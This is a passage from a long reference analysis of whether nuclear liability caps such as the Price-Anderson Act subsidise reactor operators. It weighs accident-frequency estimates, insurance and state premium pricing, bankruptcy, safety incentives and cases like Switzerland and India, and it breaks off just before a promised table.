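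Günther, Karau and colleagues (2011), in *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks*, put the sum to insure at €6,090 billion, about 14 times IRSN's total for a major accident. At the time, German operators had to show cover of €2.5 billion. They calculated that each insured plant would pay €19.5 billion a year to build up the full sum over 100 years. The charge per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity would be between €0.139 and €2.36 over that period, or between €3.96 and €67.30 if the sum were built up over ten years.

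These figures are easy to reproduce. Someone who saves the same amount every year at interest rate r, and wants to have a sum K after T years, must put in

K × r / ((1 + r)^T − 1)

With K = €6,090 billion, r = 2% and T = 100, the annual payment is €19.5 billion. With T = 10 it is €556 billion, 28.5 times as much, and the prices per kilowatt-hour rise by the same factor. For each period, the higher price is 17 times the lower one. Germany had 17 reactors, so the lower price is apparently based on one fund shared by all of them, and the higher price on a separate fund for each. If this reconstruction is right, the whole range from €0.139 to €67.30, a factor of more than 480, comes from the time allowed to build a fund and the number of funds, not from disagreement about how often accidents happen.

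A savings plan of this kind isn't insurance, because an insurer collects premiums in proportion to the risk and relies on its capital and other policies to cover the rest of a loss. If the accident came in the third year of the 100-year plan, a plant's fund would hold about €60 billion, 1% of the sum it was supposed to cover. As a premium without loading, €19.5 billion a year per plant would imply a €6 trillion disaster at each reactor every 312 years, and one somewhere in Germany every 18 years. The shared fund implies one in 5,300 reactor-years. That rate is within the interval for large releases, but here it applies to an accident far costlier than any so far.

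The study also includes a premium that varies with the assumed probability, from €0.01 to €305.83 a year (presumably in billions), so the highest value is about 30,000 times the lowest. Lévêque notes that the study's damage scenarios range from €199 billion to €5,566 billion, and that the highest combines shifting winds with light rain over an area where millions of people live.

Laureto and Pearce (2016), in *Nuclear insurance subsidies cost from post-Fukushima accounting based on media sources*, used the cost of Fukushima reported by newspapers and news agencies to estimate subsidies in other countries. They put the equivalent US subsidy at between $192 million and $4.4 billion per reactor and concluded that it was clearly substantial, though they acknowledged that the reported costs vary widely and are incomplete.

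Those amounts are per reactor, not per reactor-year. Spread over a 40-year life, they come to between $4.8 million and $110 million per reactor-year, by this reference's arithmetic. For about 100 US reactors, the higher amount totals $440 billion, roughly a high estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident. Using the higher amount is therefore equivalent to assuming one such accident every 4,000 reactor-years, which is two and a half times the historical frequency of large releases.

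### Old reactors and unforeseen causes

The main objection to using the record is that it covers reactors and regulators that no longer exist. Several of the early melts happened in gas-cooled or sodium-cooled reactors unlike anything in the US fleet today. Chernobyl was a Soviet design under a Soviet regulator. Operators and regulators have changed equipment, training and emergency procedures after each major accident. Lévêque cites an American industry study in which the average core-melt frequency of US plants fell fivefold from the early 1990s. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission said of its own figures that using the historical frequency amounts to assuming that old reactors keep running with no improvements after Fukushima.

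The usual reply is that the engineers had missed what caused the accidents. Lévêque describes what they missed at Fukushima. A Japanese research institute's model gave a yearly chance of less than 1 in 50,000 for an earthquake above magnitude 8 at the site, although historians had identified six such earthquakes on that coast since 869, about one every 200 years. The designers based the sea wall on a three-metre wave that had struck Chile in 1960 and doubled that height for safety, but the wave that hit Fukushima was more than ten metres high. Safety studies generally assumed that grid power would return within 24 hours, but at Fukushima it took 11 days.

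The risk analyst Woody Epstein later estimated that the annual probability of a core melt at the Fukushima plant from an earthquake followed by a wave of over eight metres was about 1 in 10,000, five times the authorised limit for all causes combined. He used historical evidence, so the method could have revealed the danger if the inputs had been right. Bizet and Lévêque add that engineering studies assume operators follow the rules, and that Fukushima showed what can happen when a regulator fails to enforce them.

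Improvements after an accident make a repeat of that accident less likely, so the raw record probably overstates the risk from modern plants. But those improvements don't show that the remaining causes are as rare as the models' estimates. Wheatley and colleagues found that accidents became less frequent after Three Mile Island and their median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, though better reporting of small events may explain part of that drop. They also found that the tail of the cost distribution grew heavier, which matters because the value of a cap depends on the most expensive accidents.

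The absence of large releases since Fukushima is only weak evidence about how often they occur. If they occurred once in 10,000 reactor-years, there would be a 57% chance of seeing none in the 5,600 or so reactor-years since then. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 30,000 reactor-years, which would take today's fleet more than 70 years.

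## Whether the cap is a subsidy, and compared with what

No American reactor accident has led to claims anywhere near the liability cap. In 1992 the economist Benjamin Zycher argued that the cap had therefore given the industry no subsidy. Heyes, writing in *Regulation* ten years later, says this argument distinguished an expected subsidy, which can have real value, from an actual one. An actual subsidy would exist only if claims from an accident exceeded the cap and somebody other than the industry had to pay. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, similarly argues that it is hard to call the Act a subsidy when the government has never paid a claim under it.

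### Free insurance in a year without a claim

Zycher is right that the estimates in this report don't describe government spending. Heyes answers that free insurance has value every year, whether or not there is a claim. Suppose an accident that exceeds the cap by $100 billion has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 at a given reactor. The protection for that reactor is worth $10 million a year on average. By Zycher's definition, the subsidy is zero in almost every year and $100 billion in the year of the accident. Over a long enough period, the two methods give the same total and differ only in when they record it. At that frequency, today's 94 reactors would have such an accident about once every 106 years, so the absence of one since 1957 is not evidence that the protection is worthless.

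During the 2002 debate over renewing the Act, Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told a Senate subcommittee that the price of electricity already includes the cost of Price-Anderson coverage. Heyes agrees, but the coverage stops at the cap, and the dispute is about damage above it. He also quotes a 1992 Department of Energy analysis that calls the limits a subsidy to the degree that they reduce operators' insurance premiums. According to that analysis, the NRC had concluded in 1983 that the limits were significant enough to count as a subsidy, though neither agency tried to measure the subsidy.

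Geoffrey Rothwell was one of the two economists who put the implicit subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year. He later concluded, in *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (2002), that there had been "no direct subsidy" through the Act, though he accepted that the government might one day make payments to victims. That conclusion may seem to support Zycher, but it is compatible with the earlier estimate because a direct subsidy is a payment and an implicit one is an avoided cost.

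Zycher returned to the subject in *Is the Nuclear Liability Limit a Subsidy, or Not?* (2016), written for The Hill, with an argument that doesn't depend on the payment record. He starts from Ronald Coase's point that the damage from an accident depends on the victims' choices as well as the operator's. If the government fully compensated owners for hurricane damage, people would build too much on exposed coasts. Zycher argues that full compensation for nuclear accidents would likewise draw too many people and businesses to live and operate near reactors. A cap leaves part of the loss with the neighbours, who can sometimes avoid it at lower cost than the operator can prevent it. On this reasoning, the right level of liability would be zero if everyone could move away at no cost.

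But he adds that operators should bear substantial liability, because containment buildings and backup cooling are obviously the cheapest way to prevent much of the damage. He also warns that a cap at the wrong level could be worse than no cap, and that a cap would serve no purpose if politicians were going to compensate the victims anyway.

That last caveat seriously weakens his argument in the United States, where the Act's stated goal is full compensation. The industry pool also pays for all provable damage up to about $16.3 billion, so the cap can only discourage people who worry about larger accidents. Moving is expensive, too. Kristen Ostling, an anti-nuclear campaigner, told a Canadian House of Commons hearing in 1997 that about 1.5 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the Pickering plant near Toronto.

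Zycher's argument about the neighbours concerns whether the cap is good policy. Even if he is right, the operator still avoids a cost that it would otherwise have to pay or insure against.

### The alternative is bankruptcy

Rothwell's other argument compares the Act with ordinary law. As Atomic Insights summarises it, a company in a hazardous business normally buys as much insurance as it can and relies on its own assets for the rest. If the damage exceeds both, the company goes bankrupt and the victims get no more. Many nuclear companies were worth less than the Price-Anderson limit at the time, so the pool could pay victims more than the responsible company could have paid alone.

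Whether victims get more money with the cap than without it depends on how much the operator could pay from its own assets and insurance. Suppose an accident does $150 billion of damage and the operator could pay $5 billion. Victims get $16.3 billion from the pool, but would have got only $5 billion from the bankrupt operator. If the operator could pay $50 billion, victims would do much better without the cap. This comparison leaves out the designers and suppliers that the Act protects. Without the Act, victims could sue them as well, although they might have to prove fault.

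Burger took a view close to Rothwell's in the 1978 Supreme Court case. He rejected the plaintiffs' argument that victims would recover no more under the Act than without it, citing the assured fund of $560 million and Congress's commitment to take further action if the fund ran out.

Bankruptcy also changes what the cap is worth to the operator. Let A be the operator's ability to pay, and S(x), as before, the yearly probability of an accident that does more than x of damage. Without a cap, the operator's liability would end at A. With one, a typical operator pays on average for all damage up to L, counting its share of accidents at other reactors. So the cap saves it

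∫ S(x) dx, from x = L to x = A

before loading. If A is larger than the worst possible damage, M, the integral stops at M and gives the same answer as the formula near the start of this report. If A is smaller than L, the result is negative, because the operator pays more on average as a member of the pool than it would by going bankrupt after its own accident.

The table shows the effect for a $150 billion accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. All figures are per reactor-year and are this reference's own calculations. With the cap, average uncompensated damage is $13.4 million in every row.

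| Operator's ability to pay | Value of the cap to the operator | Average uncompensated damage without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | −$1.1 million | $14.5 million |
| $16.3 billion | $0 | $13.4 million |
| $50 billion | $3.4 million | $10.0 million |
| $100 billion | $8.4 million | $5.0 million |
| $150 billion or more | $13.4 million | $0 |

Most published estimates correspond to the bottom row, because they assume that without a cap the operator would pay for or insure all the damage. Rothwell's argument corresponds to the top row, where the Act makes victims better off at the industry's expense.

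An operator in the top row might still prefer the Act, even though it gives up $1.1 million a year on average. The Act limits what the operator owes after its own accident, so it may survive one. The Act also gives its suppliers protection that they would otherwise demand in their contracts.

A company may be able to pay much less after an accident than it was worth before, because the reactor may be worthless. Horst's dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power* (2006), considers a company whose only asset is one plant. If an accident destroys the plant, the company is destroyed too, so unlimited liability makes little difference unless the company has other assets or insurance. For such a company, A might be no more than the $500 million its insurance policy covers. If a large parent company owned it, the value of the cap would depend on whether victims could claim the parent's assets.

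Repeal could also lead to something other than a return to ordinary bankruptcy law. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, wants Congress to repeal the Act, hand safety and insurance regulation to the private sector, and lift the antitrust rules that restrict collaboration between nuclear companies. The companies might then form a pool of their own. Valuing the present cap against that alternative would require estimates of what the pool would charge and how safe its members' reactors would be.

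### The most a cap can be worth to an operator

In the second chapter of his dissertation, Horst builds the definition of the subsidy on the operator's profit. An operator earns Q a year after ordinary running costs, spends x on safety, and has an accident with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If it must pay y after an accident, its average profit is

Q − x − p(x) × y

The operator chooses x to maximize this, and closes the plant if the maximum is a loss. The subsidy is the operator's profit with the cap minus its profit without the cap.

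A hypothetical plant earns $100 million a year with the cap in place. Without the cap, its owner would have to pay for or insure against another $1 billion a year in expected damages. The plant would then lose $900 million a year, so the owner would close it. If closing costs nothing, the owner's profit would fall from $100 million to zero, so the cap is worth $100 million a year. The usual method puts the subsidy at $1 billion, which overstates the cap's value by the $900 million the plant would have lost by staying open.

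Closing a plant costs money. If it brought forward expenses equivalent to $20 million a year, the owner would pay up to $120 million a year to keep the cap. An owner who could escape most of the $1 billion through bankruptcy might not close the plant, and the cap would then be worth less than $100 million.

This ceiling depends on the electricity market. If the price of power fell and the same plant earned only $10 million a year, the cap would be worth at most $10 million, although the reactor would be no safer.

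The ceiling also rules out some of the largest published figures as measures of what operators gain. At 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average US price in 2006 according to Atomic Insights, a 1,000-megawatt reactor has annual revenue of about $670 million. The German study's annual charge of €19.5 billion per plant is many times that, so an operator would close the plant rather than pay it.

Norman Rubin, whose group Energy Probe challenged Canada's liability cap in court, reports in *The nuclear liability case is over* that the judge thought reactors' continued operation "would be in jeopardy" without the law. If the judge was right, the cap was worth roughly the whole profit of those reactors. We would still know little about the size of the risk, because a plant would close whether its expected liability was slightly more than its profit or a hundred times as much.

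### Savings on safety

Horst's definition also includes money the operator saves by taking less care. Written out, with ŷ for capped liability, y for uncapped liability, and x̂ and x for the safety spending the operator would choose in each case, the subsidy is

(x − x̂) + (p(x) × y − p(x̂) × ŷ)

The first bracket is the saving on safety and the second is the saving on expected liability. (Horst's printed version has the signs reversed.)

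Suppose again that a $150 billion accident has a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the operator alone is responsible for damage up to the $16.3 billion cap. Extra safety equipment costing $5 million a year would cut the probability to 1 in 30,000. These numbers are invented for this reference.

The safety equipment costs $5 million a year. With the cap, it would lower the operator's expected liability from $1.6 million to $0.5 million a year, so the operator wouldn't buy it. Without the cap, it would lower expected liability from $15 million to $5 million a year, so the operator would buy it. The operator's total annual cost is therefore $1.6 million with the cap and $10 million without it. The cap saves the operator $8.4 million a year, including the $5 million it would otherwise spend on the equipment.

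The usual method gives $13.4 million because it applies today's accident probability to the damage above the cap. That estimate is always too high if the operator can respond to losing the cap by making the plant safer. Without the cap, the operator could change nothing and pay the extra $13.4 million, so it would buy safety equipment only if doing so cost it less overall.

Regulation can remove some or all of the gain. If the regulator requires the equipment, the operator spends the $5 million with or without the cap, and the cap's value falls to about $4.5 million. If the regulator demanded another $4.5 million of safety spending only from operators with a cap, the benefit would disappear. Horst describes cases in which a regulator uses up the operator's whole gain this way, and a capped plant can end up safer than an uncapped one because the operator has to spend its insurance savings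 on safety.

Ian Wilson of the Canadian Nuclear Association made a practical version of this argument in the Toronto Star, in *Nuclear act loopholes under fire* (Ward, 1989). He said that the industry's "real premium" was the containment systems and safety measures that its licences required. This is a fair point about equipment that regulators demand because liability is low, but not about equipment that an operator would have bought anyway if it faced the full cost of an accident. Zycher's remark about containment suggests that much of the equipment is of the second kind. Wilson also said that ratepayers, not the industry, were getting a free ride because they had the insurance without paying the premium. He therefore accepted that the cap has value and disputed only who receives it.

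Horst's model assumes that operators know exactly how much damage an accident would do, that regulators know only the range across all plants, and that each plant can have an accident of only one size. Horst calls these assumptions unsatisfactory. The model is more useful for defining the subsidy than for measuring it.

### The risk left with the public

The public's loss has no such limit. In the example of the plant that earns $100 million, people outside the plant bear another $1 billion a year of expected damage while it runs. If that damage rose to $10 billion a year, the cap would still be worth only $100 million to the owner.

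Whether the cap keeps plants open or raises their profits depends on its value to the operator. The expected uncompensated damage measures how much harm from accidents is missing from the price of electricity. Most of the estimates in earlier sections measure this damage when they leave out loading. Even without a cap, damage beyond the operator's ability to pay would go uncompensated.

Whether the plant should run depends on both amounts and on how much more its electricity is worth to customers than they pay. Suppose that difference is $200 million a year. With the owner's $100 million, the plant's benefits total $300 million a year, which is less than the $1 billion of risk left with the public, so society would be better off closing it. If the difference were $1.5 billion, society would be better off keeping it open, even though the cap would still be a subsidy. Horst also concludes that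 a cap could make society better or worse off, depending on the numbers. He acknowledges that his measure of welfare ignores who suffers the harm.

Faure and Fiore count the public money promised to victims in France as a second subsidy, in addition to the limit on liability. They note that the American Act no longer contains an equivalent promise of public money.

Other ways of making electricity also leave costs with the public. Heyes and Liston-Heyes compared their Canadian results, typically less than 1 Canadian cent per kilowatt-hour, with a 1992 study of other power plants in Ontario. That study estimated environmental harm at 3.5 cents for existing coal plants with scrubbers and 1.4 cents for efficient gas plants. The faulty curve fitting inflated their nuclear figures, so the gap was probably wider than they thought, at least for accident risk. They left out nuclear power's other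 environmental effects.

### Whether a cap makes reactors less safe

The standard economic argument is that a company takes the right amount of care only if it expects to pay for all the harm it might cause. Faure and Fiore, drawing partly on *The economics of nuclear accident law* (Trebilcock and Winter, 1997), apply this argument to reactor operators and add that the operator must also be solvent. Repealing a cap would therefore restore the incentive only up to the operator's ability to pay.

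Heyes and Liston-Heyes identify two decisions that a cap can distort. An operator has too little reason to prevent accidents, since other people bear some of the cost. It also has too little reason to stop an accident from getting worse, because it does not pay for damage above the cap. The American pool weakens these incentives further, since the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same retrospective premium as every other owner.

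The usual reply is that regulation and the operator's own losses supply the missing incentive. Burger rejected a lower court's finding that the Price-Anderson Act tended to encourage irresponsibility, writing that it could not "withstand careful scrutiny". He reasoned that the cap did not change the detailed review every plant had to pass to get a licence, and that the utility itself would suffer "perhaps the largest damages" in an accident and might go bankrupt.

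Three Mile Island, the following year, fits his description. A newspaper report cited by Horst put the cost of cleaning up the damaged reactor at $433 million, about six times the $71 million that insurers paid for off-site claims and legal costs. The owner also spent a reported $250 million on retraining and improvements at the surviving reactor. Even without an accident, an operator can lose a great deal of money if its plant has to shut down. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC fined the owner about $6 million, but repairs and replacement power reportedly cost the owner hundreds of millions.

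An operator's own losses are a much weaker incentive to prevent accidents whose damage exceeds the cap. In the French estimates by Pascucci-Cahen and Momal, a core melt with a massive release does about eight times as much off-site damage as one with a limited release, leaving aside lost trade and power production, but costs at the plant are only a third higher. An operator with no liability would still have a strong reason to prevent the melt. It would have little financial reason to pay for a containment building strong enough to hold in the radiation afterwards, so the public depends on the regulator for that protection.

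One issue in the Canadian case was how well regulators do this. Michael Trebilcock, a law professor, and Ralph Winter, an economist, wrote a report arguing that Canada's C$75 million cap subsidised nuclear power. In testimony that Heyes quotes in Regulation, Winter said an internal memo from Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran most of the country's reactors, showed that the company had discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more. Under cross-examination he maintained that the cap made accidents more likely. Asked about the size of the effect, he said he could not give a precise estimate and did not believe anyone could.

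Ontario Hydro's lawyer, Lawrence Leonoff, had already called the economic argument "spurious" in the Ward article, pointing out that the company's employees lived nearby and worked in the plants. But people who care about safety still have budgets, and the argument is mainly about the size of those budgets.

The judge sided with the industry. The president of the Canadian Nuclear Association told a Canadian House of Commons hearing in April 1997 that the judge had found that the industry's safety culture developed independently of the liability limit. One of the plaintiffs later told a parliamentary committee that the plaintiffs had lost largely because their arguments seemed theoretical (openparliament.ca).

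Four months after the hearing, Ontario Hydro halted production at seven reactors. Heyes and Liston-Heyes note that a report had criticised management and training at its plants and called safety there only "minimally acceptable". The episode is evidence against relying on safety culture alone, but it doesn't show that the cap was to blame. Ontario Hydro was also a publicly owned monopoly, so it may not have responded to liability as a private company would.

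There is a little statistical evidence from the United States. Dubin and Rothwell, cited by Horst, studied how quickly operators took up opportunities to improve safety. Operators of less reliable plants moved faster, which suggests that the prospect of losing output does motivate them. Operators of plants in densely populated areas did not move faster, although an accident there would do more damage. This could be because operators paid little attention to off-site harm, or because regulators set the same timetable for everyone. A proper test would need similar reactors with and without a cap, but every American power reactor has had a cap.

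This also limits what anyone can infer from estimated accident probabilities. As Winter agreed in court, these estimates reflect current standards of care and regulation. An estimate of the public's risk therefore already includes the effect of any carelessness that the cap encourages, but it can't show how much that risk would fall if the cap were removed.

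## What operators, insurers and governments reveal by their choices

Koplow (2011), in *Nuclear Power*, a subsidy study written for the non-profit Union of Concerned Scientists, objected to the low estimates by Falk and Fiore. If the liability cap is worth only thousands of dollars per reactor-year, Koplow argued, it is odd that the nuclear industry has defended it for more than half a century. Even if the companies don't know the probability of an accident, they presumably know what they would give up to keep the cap.

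### Statements on the record

Supporters of nuclear power have often called the cap essential. Vice President Dick Cheney said in 2001 that nobody would invest in nuclear plants if the Price-Anderson Act lapsed. According to Heyes and Liston-Heyes, Charles Bair, a vice-president of New Brunswick Power in Canada, said in 1994 that the cap had been a prerequisite for the company's decision to build its Point Lepreau reactor. The credit rating agency Fitch wrote in 2006 that the Act's renewal the previous year was "vital to encouraging further nuclear investment".

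Cheney wanted Congress to renew the Act, and Bair's company benefited from a cap that opponents were then challenging in court. Fitch had less at stake, although it earns fees from companies whose debt it rates. Speakers also risk nothing by making such statements. In 1954 General Electric advertised that within ten years companies would finance and build reactors without government subsidy, so the industry has a poor record of forecasting how much help it needs.

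Some critics of the industry agree that the cap is valuable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it the privilege the industry might find hardest to do without. Greenpeace's *Le risque non assuré des centrales nucléaires* (2009) quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's commentary on an international liability treaty, which describes the limit as "clearly designed as an advantage for the operator".

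None of these statements gives an amount. Even if Bair was right, the cost that would have stopped Point Lepreau could have been expected damages, expensive insurance or more expensive loans.

The campaigns to renew the Act are weaker evidence of a large subsidy than they seem, because reactors that already have its protection keep it for as long as they operate. Renewal matters for reactors not yet built and for contractors who need protection under new contracts. If a renewal covered ten new reactors for 40 years each, then by this reference's arithmetic the cap would be worth $6 million in total at the $15,000 per reactor-year that follows from Falk's inputs, and $5.4 billion at the $13.4 million derived from the accident record. Even at the lower value, several companies sharing the cost of a modest lobbying campaign might find it worthwhile.

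### What owners insure for themselves

Koplow compared two kinds of insurance for Calvert Cliffs 3, a reactor that Constellation Energy planned in Maryland but never built. Going by the company's policies for its existing reactors, the owner would have had about $6.5 billion of cover for damage to its own property and lost output. That is about 14 times its share of the cover for off-site damage, which came to about $450 million in present value.

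The ratio is less striking on inspection. About $3.2 billion of the owner's cover was for certain terrorist attacks, and it was a single limit shared among several properties. Without it, the ratio falls to about 7. Victims could also have drawn on the whole industry's retrospective premiums, which brought the money available for off-site damage to $12.7 billion before discounting, almost twice the owner's cover for itself. (The ratios without terrorism cover and against the whole pool are this reference's own.)

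The industry says its liability policies are small because insurers can't supply more, and Koplow uses the comparison to question this. If insurers can put up billions for one reactor's owner, perhaps they would also sell more liability cover at a higher price. This is plausible up to a point, but an insurer's losses on a plant are limited to what the plant is worth, which it roughly knows, whereas liability claims could come from millions of people and continue for decades.

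Owners have also limited their losses by holding reactors in separate companies. According to a 2004 government audit that Koplow cites, stand-alone limited liability companies owned nearly 30% of American reactors. This structure makes it harder for claimants to reach a parent company's assets, but it also has tax advantages, so its use doesn't prove that owners feared an accident.

### What insurers and governments charge

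Several European governments have covered nuclear risks that private insurers refused, and have charged operators for the cover. These fees might seem to show what the missing market price would be.

A Belgian law in force from 2016 covered more kinds of environmental damage and extended the time limit for injury claims from 10 to 30 years. Insurers saw the new risks as a "ticking time bomb", according to The Brussels Times' *State guarantee for Belgian nuclear sites being prepared*. The government responded with a guarantee for whatever operators could not insure, up to €1.2 billion. NucNet (2017), an industry news agency, reported that the European Commission approved the plan in 2017 because the fee operators would pay for it was high enough to give them no economic advantage and leave room for private competitors.

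The Belgian fee adds little information about the risk, though, because the government based it on the premiums that insurers were charging in 2017. The guarantee also had nothing to cover in its first year. By 2022 private insurers were covering the full amount required of operators, according to the government announcement *Responsabilité civile dans le domaine de l’énergie nucléaire* (SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre, 2022).

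Something similar happened in Sweden. In 2023, Riksgälden, the national debt office, found that two operators had insufficient cover. Two years later, private insurers covered everything the law required, including €1.2 billion for each of the three companies with working reactors, as *Riksgäldskontorets bedömning av säkerheter för ersättningsansvar vid radiologiska olyckor 2025* (2025) shows.

The price of cover can be estimated from a footnote in that assessment. Part of the cover comes from ELINI, a mutual insurer that can ask its policyholders for more money after an accident. The debt office calculated that a demand for ten times the annual premium would cost Swedish operators between €91,000 and €8.5 million, so the largest annual premium is about €850,000. If that premium pays for ELINI's maximum cover of €272.4 million, the price is about €3,100 a year per million euros of cover.

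The United States also once charged for a guarantee. While the federal government still promised to pay part of the damage, the Atomic Energy Act set an annual fee of $30 per megawatt of a reactor's thermal power. The fee for a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, which can generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, was $90,000 a year.

| Cover | Amount | Yearly price | Price per million of cover |
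|---|---|---|---|
| US government, large reactor, 1973 | $465 million | $90,000 | $190 |
| US private insurers, one-reactor site, 2025 | $500 million | $1.1 million | $2,200 |
| ELINI, Swedish reactor operator, 2025 | €272 million | €850,000 | €3,100 |

(The prices per million are this reference's calculations.) The government's price was low partly because its cover began only after $95 million of private insurance had run out. If insurers had extended their fixed pricing rule to the government's layer, they would have charged roughly $60,000 to $80,000 for it. The federal fee was therefore not an obvious bargain, but a flat rate set by statute is weak evidence of how likely Congress thought an accident was.

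### How Switzerland sets its premium

Switzerland has had to explain in more detail what it charges for nuclear accident cover. Operators must have cover of €1.2 billion, plus 10% for interest and court costs. Private insurers provide most of it, but they exclude war and claims made after a long delay, and they provide only half of the cover for damage from radiation within the legal limits. The state covers these gaps for a premium, which goes into a fund that held 560 million Swiss francs at the end of 2025, according to UVEK's *Erläuterungen zur Revision vom November 2026 der KHV* (2026). The energy ministry also uses the document to explain a new way of setting the premiums.

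The old formula inferred the probability of an accident from private premiums and earlier state premiums, and assumed that every accident would use up the full cover. Its results made little sense. The state premium for Mühleberg, a closed plant, was higher than for the working plants at Gösgen and Leibstadt, and the calculated premium rose whether private premiums went up or down. Consultants suggested a model based on a detailed breakdown of private premiums, but insurers would not disclose the breakdown because they regard it as a trade secret. This supports Heyes's doubts about inferring accident probabilities from premiums, since even a government that sells the same kind of cover can't see how insurers set their prices.

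The new formula starts from 383 accident scenarios by experts at the plant operators' own association. Prime Re Solutions' *Neue Bemessungsgrundlage für die Bundesprämie gemäss Kernenergiehaftpflichtgesetzgebung mit expertenbasierten EVT-Modell* (2025), the consultants' report on the model, defines the premium as

Premium = expected claims + 25% of the standard deviation of claims

The standard deviation measures how widely annual claims vary around their average. For a rare disaster, it is much larger than the average, because claims are zero in nearly every year but very large when a disaster happens.

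Suppose an accident with yearly probability p always uses up the full cover, C. The formula then becomes

Premium = C × (p + 0.25 × √p)

If p is 1 in 10,000, the premium is $2,600 a year per million dollars of cover, of which only $100 is for expected claims. If p is 1 in a million, the premium is about $251, of which $1 is for expected claims. The accident is a hundred times rarer, but the price falls only about tenfold. (These examples, and the American one that follows, are this reference's arithmetic.)

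The formula also casts doubt on the American estimates based on premiums. Under Dubin and Rothwell's assumption about loading, today's average premium implies an accident that exhausts the $500 million policy about once in 650 reactor-years. If American insurers priced their policies by the Swiss formula, the same premium would imply one in about 14,000 reactor-years, and expected claims would be only 3% of the premium. There is no evidence that they use it, but it is a serious attempt by actuaries to price the same kind of risk.

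Neither the Swiss state nor the insurers price the very large accidents that matter most to the value of the American cap. The scenarios put all damage above 250 million francs in a single category, and the state's cover stops at the same €1.2 billion as private insurance. Governments and insurers have recently shown they can cover risks that once looked uninsurable. This supports Koplow's suspicion about supply, but only for amounts below a tenth of the American cap.

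### Reactors that run without a cap

Cheney's claim can be checked against several countries that put no limit on the operator's liability. Germany abolished its cap in 1985, and reactors kept running there until the government's phase-out closed the last three in April 2023. Switzerland still has three working plants under unlimited liability. Sweden removed its limit in January 2022, and its reactors kept running too.

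These cases show that a cap isn't necessary to keep a reactor open. They are weaker evidence about investment, because the German and Swiss owners had started building their plants before the limits were abolished. An owner who has already paid for a reactor may accept a risk that would have deterred a new investor.

Japan is a better test of whether companies will invest without a liability cap. Its 1961 law made operators liable without limit, and power companies later built more than 50 reactors. But the same law required the government to help an operator whose liability exceeded its financial cover, if help was necessary and parliament agreed. Investors could reasonably expect a rescue, and the state provided one after Fukushima.

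Governments may lead operators to expect state help with compensation without promising it in law. According to Greenpeace, Belgium's economics minister said in 1985 that the pressure to compensate victims would be so great that somebody would end up paying one way or another. An operator that expects this help has less to fear from unlimited liability.

An operator without a liability cap doesn't have to buy unlimited insurance. Swiss and Swedish operators insure the required €1.2 billion and could lose their other assets if claims go higher, but bankruptcy would end their payments. Removing a cap therefore costs an operator much less than full cover would, unless the law requires full cover. This would explain how reactors can run without a cap in Europe even though their operators might not be able to afford insurance for the whole risk.

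### Suppliers and India's new law

The companies that design and equip reactors have resisted liability most strongly. According to Koplow, a group of nuclear contractors told the US Department of Energy in 1998 that without the Price-Anderson Act the department would lose "most, if not all, well-capitalized, competent bidders". Kenneth Hall, an insurance manager at General Electric, told a congressional hearing in 1986 that changes in the courts had made the damages from a major accident much harder to predict, and the Act more essential.

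A supplier may earn a modest profit on one contract while putting a large, diversified company at risk, and it has little control over how the operator runs the plant for the next 40 years or more. Bankruptcy limits the losses of a small, separately owned operator to its own assets, but General Electric had far more to lose.

India provides a test because its 2010 liability law capped what operators owed but left suppliers exposed. The operator's limit was 15 billion rupees (about $170 million at the 2025 exchange rate). If faulty equipment caused an accident, the operator could recover its payments from the supplier. Suppliers also feared that another section would let victims sue them under ordinary law, possibly without limit. American companies wanted all liability to rest with the operator, as it does in most nuclear countries, and none built a reactor under the 2010 law. Russia's state-owned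 Rosatom continued to build at Kudankulam.

In December 2025 India replaced that law with the SHANTI Act, which largely met the suppliers' demand. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if somebody caused the damage on purpose. The Act also replaced the operator's single liability limit of 15 billion rupees with limits that rise with reactor size, from 1 billion rupees for the smallest to 30 billion for the largest. It opened the industry to private companies as well.

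Expected damages are too small to explain the suppliers' earlier refusal. By this reference's own calculation, even if the yearly chance of an accident were 1 in 10,000 and the supplier had to repay the full 15 billion rupees, its expected cost would be about $17,000 a year, compared with a contract worth billions of dollars. Unlimited claims under other laws are a more likely reason. Disputes over electricity prices and the 2017 bankruptcy of Westinghouse, one of the main American suppliers, also delayed projects.

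Japan had the opposite arrangement, with unlimited liability for operators and protection for suppliers, and American companies supplied reactors there. The contrast suggests that much of the Price-Anderson Act's value to the industry comes from its protection of suppliers. An estimate based only on the operator's expected damages would leave out that value.

### What share prices could show

Share prices could in principle reveal the cap's value to owners. If the cap saves a company money every year, news that it might disappear should lower the company's share price immediately. The best opportunities to test this came in March 1977, when a federal court struck down the American cap, and in June 1978, when the Supreme Court restored it.

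Suppose a utility with three reactors had shares worth $2 billion, and investors valued a permanent yearly cost at ten times its amount. If the cap were worth $60 million per reactor-year, as Dubin and Rothwell estimated, losing it would wipe out $1.8 billion of the company's value. At Horst's $33,000, the loss would be about $1 million, or 0.05%, and nobody could distinguish it from ordinary trading. A fall of 1% would correspond to about $670,000 per reactor-year. A share-price study could therefore rule out the highest estimates but not choose among the lowest. (The utility is invented, and the arithmetic is this reference's own.)

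The court rulings are also an imperfect test. Investors may have expected the Supreme Court to reverse the first decision. State regulators, who set most electricity prices at the time, might also have let utilities pass new insurance costs on to customers. Share prices would then have hardly moved even if the cap was valuable.

Most published share-price studies concern accidents. Hill and Schneeweis found in a 1983 Journal of Finance article that utilities with nuclear plants lost more value after Three Mile Island than other utilities did. The fall can't be read as a price for liability, because liability law didn't change that week and investors had many other reasons to sell, including the prospect of shutdowns and stricter regulation.

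### Why the cap can be worth more than expected damage

The table uses the Swiss formula to give one answer to Koplow's question. It assumes the $150 billion accident from earlier examples, which exceeds the American cap by $133.7 billion. The middle column gives the price for one reactor by itself, and the last column assumes that one insurer covers all 94 operating reactors and that their accidents are unrelated. All figures are this reference's own calculations, in dollars per reactor-year.

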